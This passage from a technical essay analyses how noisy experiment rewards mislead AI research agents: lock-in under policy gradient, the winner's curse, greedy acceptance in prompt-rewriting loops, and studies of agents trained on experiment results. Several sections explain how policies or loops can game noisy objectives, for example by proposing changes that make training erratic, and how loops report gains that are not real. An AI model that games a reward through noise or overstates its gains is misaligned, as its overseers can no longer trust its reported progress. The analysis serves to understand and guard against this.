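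The theorem doesn't limit how long convergence can take, so the policy could still stay on a worse option for a long time. The paper's simulation used four options with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. At η = 1 and η = 10, all ten runs converged. At η = 100, one run in ten was still far from the best option after a million steps, and at η = 1,000, three runs in ten were.

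In the running example, suppose bad luck has reduced A's probability to 1 in 10,000 at η = 0.3. The policy then tries A about once in 10,000 experiments, or once in 174 days at 25 minutes per experiment. A's probability takes about 56,000 experiments on average, or 2.6 years, to return to 50%. The policy will recover eventually, but long after the training budget has run out.

According to Lattimore, a 2025 paper by Baudry and colleagues showed that, with two options, regret grows only logarithmically when η is at most Δ but can grow faster when η is larger. The lock-in formula helps explain this threshold, since with σ = 1, η = Δ corresponds to c = 1. The chance that the policy ever sinks to odds of K to 1 against A is K^(−c), and the time to recover grows roughly in proportion to K, so the expected delay is about K^(1 − c). If c exceeds 1, deep drops are so rare that they add little to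 the average delay. If c is below 1, the deepest drops account for most of it.

In the simulation with four options, Δ is 0.15 and σ is 0.1, so c = 1 when η = 15. The stuck runs appeared only above that value, but this is a loose check because the simulation used ten runs per setting and four options instead of two.

When η is below the threshold, policy gradient does very well with two options. In the running example at η = 0.15, Lattimore's bound limits the expected regret over 10,000 experiments to 31 points, compared with 61 from the Lai–Robbins formula. The two results are consistent because the Lai–Robbins formula covers algorithms that must work for any gap, while choosing η safely below the gap Δ requires knowing Δ.

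A research agent doesn't know the gap Δ between two ideas, and the gap varies from pair to pair. At η = 0.15, the risk of lock-in is 27% for two ideas 0.05 points apart, compared with 0.3% for a gap of 0.3. But with the smaller gap, the wrong choice loses only 0.05 points each time. That loss becomes serious when a strong baseline leaves only small improvements to find.

### Why many ideas make it worse

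With more than two ideas, a lucky idea can gain from the weakness of the others. Let idea 1 be the best and idea a a rival that is worse by Δ_a. Lattimore shows that the difference between their scores changes on average by

η[π(a)Δ_a + (π(1) − π(a))R],

where R is how far the policy's average reward falls below the best idea's. The first term always favours the best idea. The second favours whichever of the two the policy already runs more often. Early in training, when the policy still proposes many poor ideas, R is large. Both good ideas then beat the average easily, and the one that runs more often collects more of the gains.

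Lattimore constructed a case with two good ideas separated by a small Δ and many ideas that are a full point worse. While the poor ideas lose their probability, the gap between the two good ones behaves roughly like a bell curve with mean 2Δ(e^(s/2) − 1) and variance η(e^s − 1), where s measures progress in eliminating the poor ideas. Signal and luck both grow as e^(s/2), so more training during this phase doesn't improve their ratio. The chance that the worse idea comes out ahead approaches

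Φ(−2Δ/√η).

Luck is smaller than the signal only if √η is below about Δ, so η must be of order Δ² or smaller. With Δ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, the risk of locking in the worse idea is about 1 in 2.5 million if there are only two ideas. If there are also many poor ideas, the worse of the two good ideas is ahead after the early phase about 16% of the time. In the running example at η = 0.15, these figures are 0.3% and 6%. All of these are rough estimates from an approximation that works best for small gaps. An early lead for the worse idea isn't yet lock-in, but it means the better idea starts behind when the choice narrows to those two.

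The theorem shows that in this construction, regret can grow in proportion to the number of experiments if η is larger than some constant times Δ². Policy gradient then in effect settles on an idea at random. This requires the number of poor ideas to be at least logarithmic in the number of experiments, and in Lattimore's simulations a single poor idea wasn't enough to produce the effect.

Lattimore also proved that a small enough learning rate prevents this, but the rate that the proof guarantees is too small to be practical. It is about 0.0006 in the running example with 10,000 experiments and some ideas a full point worse than the best. At that rate, the average path to 95% would take about 70,000 experiments, even with only two ideas. The proof uses crude constants, so somewhat higher rates are probably safe, but the dependence on Δ² remains.

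That analysis treats training as continuous. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, extends the positive result to ordinary step-by-step updates. The safe learning rate there is of order

Δ_min²/(Δ_max ln n),

where Δ_min is the smallest gap to the best idea, Δ_max the largest, and n the number of experiments. If all the other ideas are equally bad, the two gaps are the same and the condition becomes linear in Δ, apart from the logarithm. The severe requirement comes from mixing large and small gaps.

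Machine-learning research has this mixture. On the nanoGPT task, a failed run lowers the reward by about 300 times as much as a 0.01 reduction in loss raises it. A policy that is learning to avoid failures will reinforce whichever working ideas it happens to try most, long before it learns which of them is best. This could have contributed to the loss of variety that Si and colleagues saw in their trained policy, though that loss could have other causes.

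Lattimore suggests raising the learning rate as training proceeds, because the danger is greatest at the start and a much larger rate carries little risk once the best idea is well ahead. *Small steps no more* makes a similar suggestion based on its simulations, in which small rates worked best early and large ones late. It is hard to know when to raise the rate, because an observer cannot tell whether the policy favours the best idea or one that got a lucky result.

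### From bandits to language models

In a language model, a lucky result for one warm-up schedule also makes similar schedules more likely, so the policy would settle on a kind of idea rather than a single idea. The two-idea formula can still be a rough guide if A and B stand for two kinds of idea and Δ for the difference between their average qualities. Variation in quality within each kind then adds to the noise, raising its variance in the running example from 1 to about 1.09.

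Such narrowing can be hard to see in the text. In Li and colleagues' experiments on chatbot prompts, ordinary GRPO cut the number of meaningfully different answers, as measured by a trained classifier, from 5.28 to 2.08, while the share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%. A research policy could likewise keep rewording the same few proposals. Wang and colleagues found that entropy, the usual measure of a policy's randomness, had a slight negative correlation with task success in their agents.

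Averaging each update over N experiments leaves the drift per update the same and divides the variance by N, so the exponent in the lock-in formula becomes NΔ/(ησ²). The risk of lock-in and the learning speed per experiment therefore both depend on η/N, the learning rate per experiment. A batch of 16 at η = 2.4 has the same risk as single experiments at η = 0.15 and learns equally fast per experiment. Larger batches at an unchanged learning rate are safer, but they use more experiments for the same progress.

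Clipping gives limited protection against a lucky result. It stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once that probability has moved by a set fraction, often 20%, from its value when the model wrote the text. It has no effect on the first update after new experiments, because no probabilities have moved yet. It also applies to each token separately, so small changes to a hundred tokens can add up to a large change in the probability of the whole idea.

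A penalty for moving away from the starting model counteracts lock-in. If the starting model proposes A and B equally often and the penalty has weight β, the drift in Z becomes proportional to Δ − βZ instead of Δ. With β = 0.25, if luck has lowered A's probability to 5%, the drift back towards A is 3.5 times as strong as without the penalty. The drift is still multiplied by p(1 − p), so recovery from an extreme probability remains slow. As before, the penalty also stops learning early, here when A's probability reaches 77%. And if the starting model already proposes B more often, the penalty pulls the policy back towards B.

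An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, has the same effect in this two-idea example. In a language model, it may only encourage varied wording. Wang and colleagues found that changing the strength of the bonus or the penalty mostly affected how varied the model's reasoning was for a given input, and did much less to make the reasoning depend on the task. Pushing entropy too high made training collapse.

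### Training on pure chance

Even a reward with no information in it can make a policy confident. Set Δ to zero in the two-idea model, so that A and B are equally good. The drift disappears but the random walk continues, and from an even start one of the ideas reaches 95% after an average of

12.9/(η²σ²)

experiments. At η = 0.15 and σ = 1 that is about 570. High confidence is therefore weak evidence that a policy has found a better idea.

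In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), random rewards improved a Qwen model's math score. A random walk can explain why the model changed but not why it improved. Random rewards should reinforce bad habits as often as good ones, so something else must have biased the changes toward improvement.

Clipping could make random rewards favour tokens that the model already gives a high probability. If a token has a probability of 90% and the clipping limit is 20%, the upper limit is 108%. No probability can reach that, so clipping never blocks an increase, but it does block decreases below 72%. Favouring likely tokens would improve the score of a model that has a good usual method for solving math problems but doesn't always use it. For models whose usual method is worse, it would do nothing or cause harm, which fits the weak results in other model families.

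The evidence on this is mixed. Bereket and Leskovec found no systematic effect of clipping on predicted probabilities, even with a limit tight enough to apply often. However, their simulated model chose a single token, and its rewards weren't random. The other explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. This also involves strengthening something the model already had, since training on random rewards might have made it recall memorized answers more reliably.

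A research agent's scores could rise in the same way if noisy rewards merely strengthened the starting model's favourite recipes and those happened to be good. Training a second copy with the rewards shuffled among the ideas in each group would help to distinguish this from learning from the experiments. Shuffling keeps the spread of the rewards but removes their connection to the ideas, so any improvement in the second copy didn't come from the experiments' results.

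## What goes wrong when only the best result is kept

Policy gradient learns from every result, including the bad ones, but many systems that search for better programs or recipes learn mainly from the best results. Evolutionary systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve use a language model to vary earlier programs, favouring those with high scores. An autoresearch loop keeps an edit only if the score improves. Other methods fine-tune a model on its best samples, or train it to maximise the best score among several samples.

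Lucky and unlucky reward errors cancel in the average policy gradient, and *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that this also holds for tasks with many steps. The errors don't cancel when the system keeps only the best result, because it keeps a lucky result and discards the unlucky ones. If 100 equally good ideas each get one run, with noise of standard deviation 1, the errors average about zero over the batch, but the best result is on average about 2.5 points too high.

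### How good the winner really is

Measure everything relative to the average proposal. An idea's true quality μ then has mean zero and variance τ², and its result y = μ + ε has variance τ² + σ². The noise is independent of quality, so the covariance between μ and y is just τ². For bell curves, the best estimate of μ given y is a straight line through zero whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of y:

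E[μ | y] = y · τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The winner's expected true lead is given by the same formula, its observed lead times τ²/(τ² + σ²). The formula still applies because the choice of winner depends only on the results, and once an idea's own result is known, the other results add no information about its quality. Statisticians call the shortfall of the true lead from the observed one the winner's curse.

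In the running example, the results have a standard deviation of √1.09 ≈ 1.04. The largest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages 2.51, so the winner looks 2.51 × 1.04 ≈ 2.6 points better than the average proposal. Its true lead is only 0.09/1.09 of that, or about 0.2 points. Without noise, the agent would have found an idea 2.51 × 0.3 ≈ 0.75 points better than average.

| Ideas, one run each | Winner's observed lead | Winner's true lead | Best idea's lead without noise |
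|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 0.33 | 1.16 |

Picking the best of 10,000 ideas by their noisy results is worse than picking the best of ten ideas whose quality the agent could measure exactly. The winner's true quality is also higher than the average proposal's only on average. With 100 ideas, the winner is worse than the average proposal about 23% of the time.

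Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. They scored each batch of about four rewrites on a small set of questions, kept the best one, and scored it again on other questions. With 16 questions, the winner's true lead over its batch was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task. Across sets of 8 to 256 questions, the formula predicted this fraction with an average error of about 6 percentage points.

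The exaggeration gets worse as a search proceeds and real differences shrink. *Rehearse* (2026) looked at logs from AutoSOTA, a system that optimises published methods. The share of AutoSOTA's changes that improved the metric fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onwards, and the average gain from a successful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. If τ falls to 0.1 in the running example, the winner of 100 still looks 2.5 points better but is really only 0.025 points better.

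Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, prove a limit on the exaggeration that holds however quality varies. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best of K results overstates its idea's quality by at most s√(2 ln K) on average. For 100 ideas and s = 1, the limit is 3.0 points, compared with the actual figure of 2.4 above. In their experiments, an agent edited the prompts and tools around a language model that plans trips. The score from one pass through the benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, so keeping the best of 10 to 30 edits after one pass each could overstate the score by 0.05 to 0.06.

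### Heavy tails and unequal noise

Bell-curve noise rarely produces extreme errors. Suppose that one run in 20 instead has a noise standard deviation of 5 points, rather than the usual 1. The highest-scoring of 100 ideas then looks 5.9 points better than average but is truly better by only about 0.07, because most top scores come from the high-noise runs. With bell-curve noise of the same overall variance, the true lead would be 0.15. When noise has heavy tails, an extreme score can be weaker evidence for an idea than a moderately good score, since it mostly indicates a high-noise run.

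Only the upper tail causes this. Runs that occasionally crash for reasons unrelated to the idea cost experiments, but they don't produce false winners.

The formula is also less accurate when true quality has heavy tails. A few catastrophic ideas raise τ without making the good ideas any better, so the formula corrects the winner's score too little. Hu and Tang's models sometimes wrote disastrous instructions, and replacing the bell curve with the actual distribution of effects cut the average error from 6 points to 3. Failed runs on the nanoGPT task would distort τ in the same way, so a developer using the formula there should leave them out.

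The winner's curse is also worse when some ideas are noisier than others. If 50 of the 100 ideas have a seed spread of 2 points but the same range of true quality as the rest, the winner comes from the noisier half about 99% of the time, and its true lead falls from 0.22 to 0.10 points. An agent that discarded the noisier half without running it would do better, with a true lead of 0.19 points.

The earlier conclusion that a policy can't learn to exploit seed noise holds when the policy learns from averages. If it learns from winners, it can raise its chance of winning by proposing changes that make training erratic, even while reporting every result honestly. *Who Moved the Frontier?* proposes an entry fee for contests that pay for improvements, and the fee has the same problem. It cancels the expected profit from luck only if no entry is noisier than planned, but entrants write the code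 that determines the noise, and nothing enforces that noise limit.

### Objectives that weight the best sample

Some training methods, such as max@K, train the policy to increase the expected reward of the best of K samples. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori et al., 2026) describes a form in which each sample gets credit equal to the amount by which its reward exceeds the highest reward among the other K − 1 samples, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. On math problems with exact grades, this encourages the model to try different approaches, since one success is enough.

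When rewards are noisy, an idea can also earn more credit through luck than a better idea earns through quality. Suppose the best of the other samples scores 2 points above average. Idea A is truly 0.3 points better than average and has σ = 1, so its average credit is 0.018. An idea of average quality with σ = 2 gets 0.167, about nine times as much, because it beats the best of the other samples far more often and by a larger margin.

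When every idea is equally noisy, better ideas still get more credit, but the incentive for variety weakens. If idea quality and seed noise are both normally distributed, the expected best of eight results is the average quality plus 1.42 × √(τ² + σ²), where τ is the idea spread and σ is the seed spread. In the running example, raising τ by 0.1 raises this objective by 0.05 points, while raising σ by 0.1 raises it by 0.14, so the objective rewards extra noise about three times as strongly as extra variety in the ideas.

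A simpler reward has the same problem. It equals the measured improvement over the current recipe, or zero when the result is worse. With one fresh run of each recipe, a change that does nothing earns 0.56 points on average, and a change truly worth 0.3 points earns 0.73, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.3 to 0.16. *Who Moved the Frontier?* proves a general version of this for payments. With independent bell-curve noise, any rule that pays for real improvements and never takes money back also pays something, on average, for a change that does nothing.

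TTT-Discover, the method that Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, uses a smoother objective. It trains a language model on one problem at a time, with the aim of finding one excellent solution. Its entropic objective is

J = log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the reward. As *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) explains, dividing J by β gives the average reward when β is close to zero and the maximum when β is very large. The gradient weights each sample by e^(βR)/E[e^(βR)], and the advantage is that weight minus one, apart from a penalty for leaving the starting model.

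Bell-curve noise multiplies the average of e^(βR) for idea a by e^(β²σ(a)²/2). If every idea has the same σ and β is fixed, this factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The average update is then the one that noiseless rewards would give, as with plain policy gradient, although single updates vary more. If σ differs between ideas, training treats idea a as though its quality were

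μ(a) + βσ(a)²/2.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues raise β until the reweighted batch reaches a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ln 2 from the original. For bell-curve rewards this means β = 1.18/√(τ² + σ²), or 1.13 in the running example. An idea with σ = 1.5 then gets a bonus 0.7 points larger than one with σ = 1, which is more than twice the true gap between A and B.

Like GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this rule produces an update of about the same size whether or not the ideas really differ. In the running example, the reweighted batch's measured score is 1.2 points higher than the original's, but its true improvement is only 0.10 points. With noiseless rewards, the true improvement would be 0.35 points. The fixed distance does limit the harm from heavy tails. In a group of 64 samples, the size TTT-Discover uses, one outlier receives at most about 31% of the total weight.

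TTT-Discover is safest where scores are exact, as they are in several of its problems, such as finding a function that proves a tighter mathematical bound. GPU programs are harder to score reliably because their running times vary. On one of the two GPU tasks, the best program took 1,556 microseconds on an AMD chip, compared with 2,516 for the best human entry, a gap far larger than the noise. On the other, the researchers tested their programs on three machines with the same type of chip. A different program was fastest on each machine, and none was significantly faster than the best human one.

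Fine-tuning on the best samples also works well with exact grades. Tian and colleagues collected eight attempts at each of 48 trip-planning tasks from a 4-billion-parameter model, kept up to three good ones per task and trained the model on them. Its score on 72 other tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.29. A program checks each plan against fixed constraints, so a high score reflects the quality of the plan rather than noise in the grading. A research agent has no such check on its ideas. In the running example, the top tenth of results score 1.8 points above average, but the ideas behind them are only 0.15 points better than average. Without noise, they would be 0.53 points better. Training on the top tenth would still help, but at less than a third of the noiseless rate.

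### The ratchet

A search that stores its best score also stores the exaggeration in that score. After 100 experiments in the running example, the stored score is about 2.6 points above the average proposal, but the recipe that produced it is only 0.2 points better than average. A rerun of that recipe would match the stored score about one time in 100. A new idea that is truly 0.75 points better than average is much better than the stored recipe, yet it would beat the stored score in a single run only 3% of the time. The stored score can never fall, and any luckier result raises it further.

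A useless change must also beat the best score so far to be kept. If an agent runs unchanged code n times, each of the n runs is equally likely to have the best score, so the nth run sets a record with probability 1/n. A hundred runs therefore give about four false improvements after the first score, most of them early.

Rerunning the old recipe for every comparison avoids the ratchet but accepts more changes that don't help. If each recipe is run once and any improvement counts, a change that does nothing passes half the time. *Who Moved the Frontier?* tested this on a small language model by renaming a variable, which cannot affect training, and the change passed 8 times out of 20.

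After accepting an edit, Tian and colleagues measured the new version with four fresh passes and required the next edit to beat the average of those passes rather than the winning score. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 over 13 rounds, and the gain was about as large on tasks the search had never used.

A solution that wins by luck also becomes the starting point for later ideas. TTT-Discover, for example, ranks its stored solutions partly by the best result derived from each, so when rewards are noisy, one lucky result among its descendants can lead to more experiments on a mediocre solution. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 310 experiments from eight runs of AI agents on the nanoGPT speedrun. Of the results that the agents read as improvements, only 16% beat the best so far in that run, yet later experiments built on 91% of them. Seed noise may explain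 only some of these errors, since an agent can also misread a log or compare with the wrong baseline.

### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang followed complete loops to see how much the curse affects the final outcome. In each round, a small Qwen model reads its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then writes four new instructions. The loop scores these on the same n questions every round and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule they call greedy acceptance. They measure true accuracy on 600 other questions.

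The noise here comes from the choice of questions, so unlike noise from a new random seed, it stays the same every time the loop scores an instruction.

The hypotheses were written down before the main study, which ran eight loops per setting. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school math problems (GSM8K). The final score was 13 to 20 points above true accuracy with 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above with 256.

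The effect on true accuracy depended on the task. On TREC, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 13.7 points with 16 questions and 24.2 with 256, so noise reduced its improvement by about 10 points. On GSM8K, no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy ended 0.6 points below the start, a change within the error margin. The larger study did not reproduce the apparent harm on Banking77 seen in an earlier set of three runs.

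False progress is easier to see when the loops start from a good instruction. With Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, and 16 questions, the reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but true accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. The same thing happened with GEPA, a widely used tool that rewrites instructions based on its failures. When GEPA started from its own best program, the reported gains were 25 points on each task, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

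Hu and Tang also tested for the ratchet. With 16 questions, when a change replaced an instruction that had itself won an earlier round, its measured gain was 5.2 points too high, while their model for fresh questions predicted 9.7. The smaller error is consistent with a bar that is already too high, because part of the luck in each new score only offsets the luck in the previous winner's score. But it doesn't show that the bar kept out real improvements. Almost none of the later rewrites were good enough to matter, and drawing new questions every round didn't raise the final gain in the one setting they tried, with three runs.

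### When chance changes do damage

Whether greedy acceptance hurts depends on how good the proposals are on average. Suppose the true effects of proposed changes have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and each test compares one fresh run of the new recipe with one of the old. Accepting every measured gain then improves the recipe on average only if the average proposal is less than about 0.05 points worse than the current recipe. If the average proposal is 0.3 points worse, the recipe loses an average of 0.10 points per round. Without noise, it would gain 0.025 points per round under the same rule and proposals.

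Hu and Tang give the threshold that makes a single decision as good as possible. If the average proposal does harm h, the loop should accept only a measured gain above

2σ²h/τ².

With h = 0.3 this is 6.7 points, which almost no result would reach, so a single run of each recipe helps little in choosing among such proposals. Bad proposals are common. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites in the detailed runs improved on the current instruction.

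In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) measured the damage when no large improvement was available. Qwen2.5 models answered school math problems with some randomness, and another language model proposed one change to their instructions per round. Greedy acceptance kept a change if the score rose on a fixed set of 40 problems. ZayxShawn then scored each accepted change without the randomness on 120 fresh problems and called it false if accuracy did not rise. The alternative, PACE, runs the old and new versions of the instructions on the same problems and accepts a change only after strong evidence for it has built up from the problems where just one version succeeds.

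Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of them were false. PACE kept less than one change per run on average. Under greedy acceptance, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The middle model lost 3.1 points, but that may be chance, given only three runs and a standard deviation of 7.0 points. The largest model lost no accuracy, although every change kept was false.

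In a second test, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction that the loop could find and remove. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PACE and greedy acceptance both recovered 57 points. With a 3-billion-parameter model, PACE recovered 74 points with little variation, while greedy acceptance averaged 54 because in some runs it also accepted seriously harmful changes.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, studied a setting closer to machine-learning research. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that predicts forest type from map data. Each round, the loop scored the changes on the same 2,000 examples and adopted the best one if it beat the current version. Over 30 runs, 75 of the roughly 390 adopted changes brought no true improvement. Their method, REUSE, requires stronger evidence as the search goes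 on, and it adopted no such changes. Yet the two loops ended with nearly the same true gains, 7.04 and 7.02 points.

| Loop | Changes per run, greedy | False | True gain, greedy | True gain, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZayxShawn, 0.5B model | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0 |
| ZayxShawn, 1.5B model | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 | −1 |
| ZayxShawn, 3B model | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| ZayxShawn, 3B model, planted fault | 3.0 | 30% | +54 | +74 |
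| Sun and colleagues, forest types | 13.0 | 19% | +7.04 | +7.02 |

The amount of noise probably explains much of the difference. A change rarely passes by luck if it is worse by more than two or three standard deviations of the measurement error. On 2,000 examples that error is small, so the false changes Sun and colleagues' loop adopted could do little harm, and real gains outweighed them. On 40 problems, each problem is worth 2.5 points, and a clearly harmful instruction can pass. Bad instructions also seem to have hurt the smallest model more than the largest.

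Damage is also more likely once the real gains have run out. *Regimes* (2026) describes one run in which a loop adopted five changes in a row. The middle ones were real improvements, but the last two were no better than chance and reduced the final gain to 0.01. The loop had no rule for stopping when progress levelled off.

Strict tests can reduce improvement more than the errors they prevent would. In Hu and Tang's study, requiring statistical significance on 16 questions reduced improvement on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two model sizes, because the test rejected most of the good changes too. Two gentler rules also ended slightly below greedy acceptance, though within the error margin. Sun and colleagues tried a test that divided a 5% error allowance equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons. It made no false changes but gained only 2.35 points, a third of the gain from greedy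 acceptance.

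## What happened when research agents learned from experiment results

Si and colleagues used standard GRPO to train Qwen3-30B, an open language model, separately on two research tasks. The first was the nanoGPT task. In the second, the model proposed changes to a program that trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve math problems, and the unmodified program reached 48.0% accuracy. Each idea's reward came from a single run, and failed runs received zero. The paper's main text reports no repeat runs and no estimate of how much results vary between random seeds.

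| Task | Reward | Ideas per update | Updates | Mean reward, start | Mean reward, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | 1 divided by the loss | 128 | 68 | 0.194 | 0.246 |
| Math training | Highest accuracy during the run | 256 | 40 | 0.253 | 0.343 |

The average reward rose on both tasks, but the best reward in each batch fluctuated with no upward trend. Si and colleagues care more about the best reward, because one breakthrough is worth more to science than many safe ideas. The proposals also became less varied. At the start, 51 of the 128 nanoGPT proposals either swapped one kind of normalisation layer for another or averaged the model's weights over several checkpoints. By the end, 119 of 128 did.

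Si and colleagues also let Claude Opus 4.5 search the nanoGPT task by revising earlier ideas, without any training, and the results showed that much better ideas existed. Claude reached a loss of 3.141, compared with 3.255 for the unmodified code. If the task is as noisy as the speedrun, that gain is about 80 seed spreads. The search took fewer than 800 ideas, while the trained policy went through some 8,700. Claude is a much stronger model than Qwen3-30B, so this is not a fair comparison of search and reinforcement learning. Claude's best recipe also averaged weights over checkpoints, which was one of the two ideas the policy favoured, so at least one of them was useful.

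### What the rewards mostly measured

Suppose a fraction f of the runs finish, and the rewards of finished runs have mean m and standard deviation s. Failed runs get zero, so the variance of the rewards in a batch is

f(1 − f)m² + fs².

The first term comes from the gap between failed and finished runs, and the second from differences among finished runs, including seed noise. If finished runs score about as well as the unmodified code, m is 0.307, and a mean reward of 0.194 implies that 63% of runs finish. The first term is then 0.022. If the losses of finished runs have a standard deviation of 0.02, the second term is about 0.000002, or one ten-thousandth of the first.

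Finished runs probably varied more than that. In the searches, GPT-5's ideas for new algorithms had an average loss of 3.894, and the best reached 3.170. That average could mean that half of the ideas ended near 3.2 and half near 4.6, or that nine in ten ended at 3.2 and one in ten at 10. In either case, failures still account for nearly 90% of the variance in rewards, and most of the remaining variance comes from the difference between bad ideas and ordinary ones.

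Most of the rise in mean reward must have come from more runs finishing, or from fewer finishing badly. If the share of runs that finished had stayed at 63% and every one of them had matched Claude's best loss, the mean reward would have risen by only 0.007, but it rose by 0.052. Si and colleagues describe the change as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066. Those numbers are the reciprocals of the mean rewards, which count every failure as zero, so they overstate the loss of the runs that finished.

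Failures also set the scale of GRPO's advantages, as described earlier. Here, an idea that performs the same as the unmodified code gets an advantage of +0.76, and one as good as Claude's best gets +0.84.

Whether an idea fails depends partly on luck, because another language model has to write the code. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own ideas for the math task, 84% of them ran. When GPT-5 implemented Sonnet's ideas, only 42% did. If two ideas each ran 63% of the time, and one gave a loss 0.01 lower whenever it ran, comparing their average rewards reliably would take nearly a million attempts at each. If failed runs were excluded, one finished run of each would be enough at the speedrun's noise level. Coding failures could obscure good ideas on this task far more than random seeds do.

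### Easy ideas or lucky ones

Si and colleagues suggest that the ideas became less varied because simple ones were easier to implement. Over the first 20 updates, the 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning failed more often than the 30% with the shortest. They suggest that longer reasoning leads to more complicated ideas, which the coding model often can't implement, so the reward favours short reasoning and simple ideas. The policy's reasoning did get much shorter on both tasks. They say that a lack of variety in the starting model and the absence of any incentive to explore may also be causes.

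Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the math task. Rewarding length kept the reasoning long, but the total reward stopped rising. Penalising similarity to the previous batch kept the ideas varied, and the rewards rose about as they had without the penalty. Adding earlier results to the prompt made no clear difference. These runs were stopped early, so they provide little evidence about longer training.

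This explanation doesn't depend on seed noise, which the experiment doesn't test for. Luck could still have influenced which of the simple ideas won, through the lock-in mechanism described earlier. The two favourites made up 40% of the proposals at the start, which gave them an advantage while the policy was learning to avoid failures. Repeating the training would help separate these causes. Luck would be the likely reason if different copies of the policy settled on different ideas, whereas the same two ideas winning every time would more likely be due to their ease or their head start.

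Seed noise probably matters more on the math task, where each experiment is itself a reinforcement learning run. If the seed spread is 5 points, as Verma assumes, the best of 256 equally good ideas would score about 14 points above average by chance. A flat maximum is therefore weak evidence about whether the policy's best ideas were improving. The reward is also the highest accuracy reached at any time during a run, which favours recipes whose accuracy fluctuates. The best search result on this task, 69.4%, was the highest of 500 ideas, so its 0.6-point lead over the best entry from a Stanford class could easily be luck.

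### Agents trained on engineering contests

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 12 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The model wrote 128 programs per update. A program that ran without error received its score on the test data as its reward, usually between −1 and 1. A program that failed received −10, plus 0.1 for each step it completed, such as loading the data.

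Failures also cause most of the variation in these rewards. If 5% of programs fail and the rest score about 0.8, the failures alone give the rewards a standard deviation of about 2.4, roughly 50 times a spread of 0.05 among working programs. The partial credit ranks failed programs by how far they got, but even a program that fails at the last step scores about −9.5. Small differences between good programs can have much influence only once nearly all programs run.

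After training, the small model's best programs beat those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model that did not get this training, by 22% on average. The small model had the best result of all the systems compared on 8 of the 12 contests. Yang and colleagues repeated the training three times, and the standard error of the final score was 0.004 or less on ten contests, so luck doesn't seem to have determined the final scores. But each score is for the best of 128 final programs as judged by the test data, which exaggerates the score and makes it steadier than a typical program's.

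They also found that a policy can settle on simple ideas because they run faster, not only because of noise. In their setup, the policy learns from each result as soon as it arrives, so programs that finish quickly contribute more updates. In one contest, the agent settled on a simple classifier that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64. Multiplying each update by the program's running time removes the bias, because an idea that takes 60 times as long returns a sixtieth as many results. With this correction, the final score was 0.663, about two standard errors higher. The nanoGPT task avoids most of this bias because every experiment runs for the same 25 minutes.

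In later and related work, agents have improved on tasks they were not trained on, though often only slightly. *ML-Agent* (2025) reports improvements on nine such tasks, six of them below 2%. Seed noise can matter a lot for gains that small. *AceGRPO* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 134 contests, with eight attempts per contest in each group, and repeated the final evaluation three times. The repeats show how much the trained agent's scores vary, but not how noisy the rewards were during training. *MLExpert* (2026) also learns from executed programs, and keeps the test data hidden from the agent. Since every reward requires running a program, *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) proposes training on predicted results instead.

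*Scientist World* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a policy can learn general lessons about research. It fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples of research attempts, then applied GRPO to 1,500 ideas that already had measured results. A fixed coding system then implemented the model's ideas for ten research papers that the model had not seen in training. On the benchmark's scale, the median idea scored 41 before training, 84 after fine-tuning and 106 after GRPO. Any luck in the stored scores stays fixed during training, but learning it can't by itself improve ideas for new papers, so the gain suggests that the policy learned something general. Ten papers are too few to tell how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

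Two studies used tasks close to nanoGPT. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) used the speedrun's goal, the time to reach a loss of 3.28, as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. Its new method, which rewards relative improvement, reached a lower loss in the same time. Rewarding time doesn't remove seed noise. In djdumpling's measurements, cutting 30 of the 1,440 training steps raised the loss by about 0.0038, so one seed spread equals the effect of cutting about 12 steps, or 0.8% of the run. An agent would struggle to detect a smaller speedup from a single run.

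*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) compared a trained agent with simpler methods after one night of experiments on a small language model.

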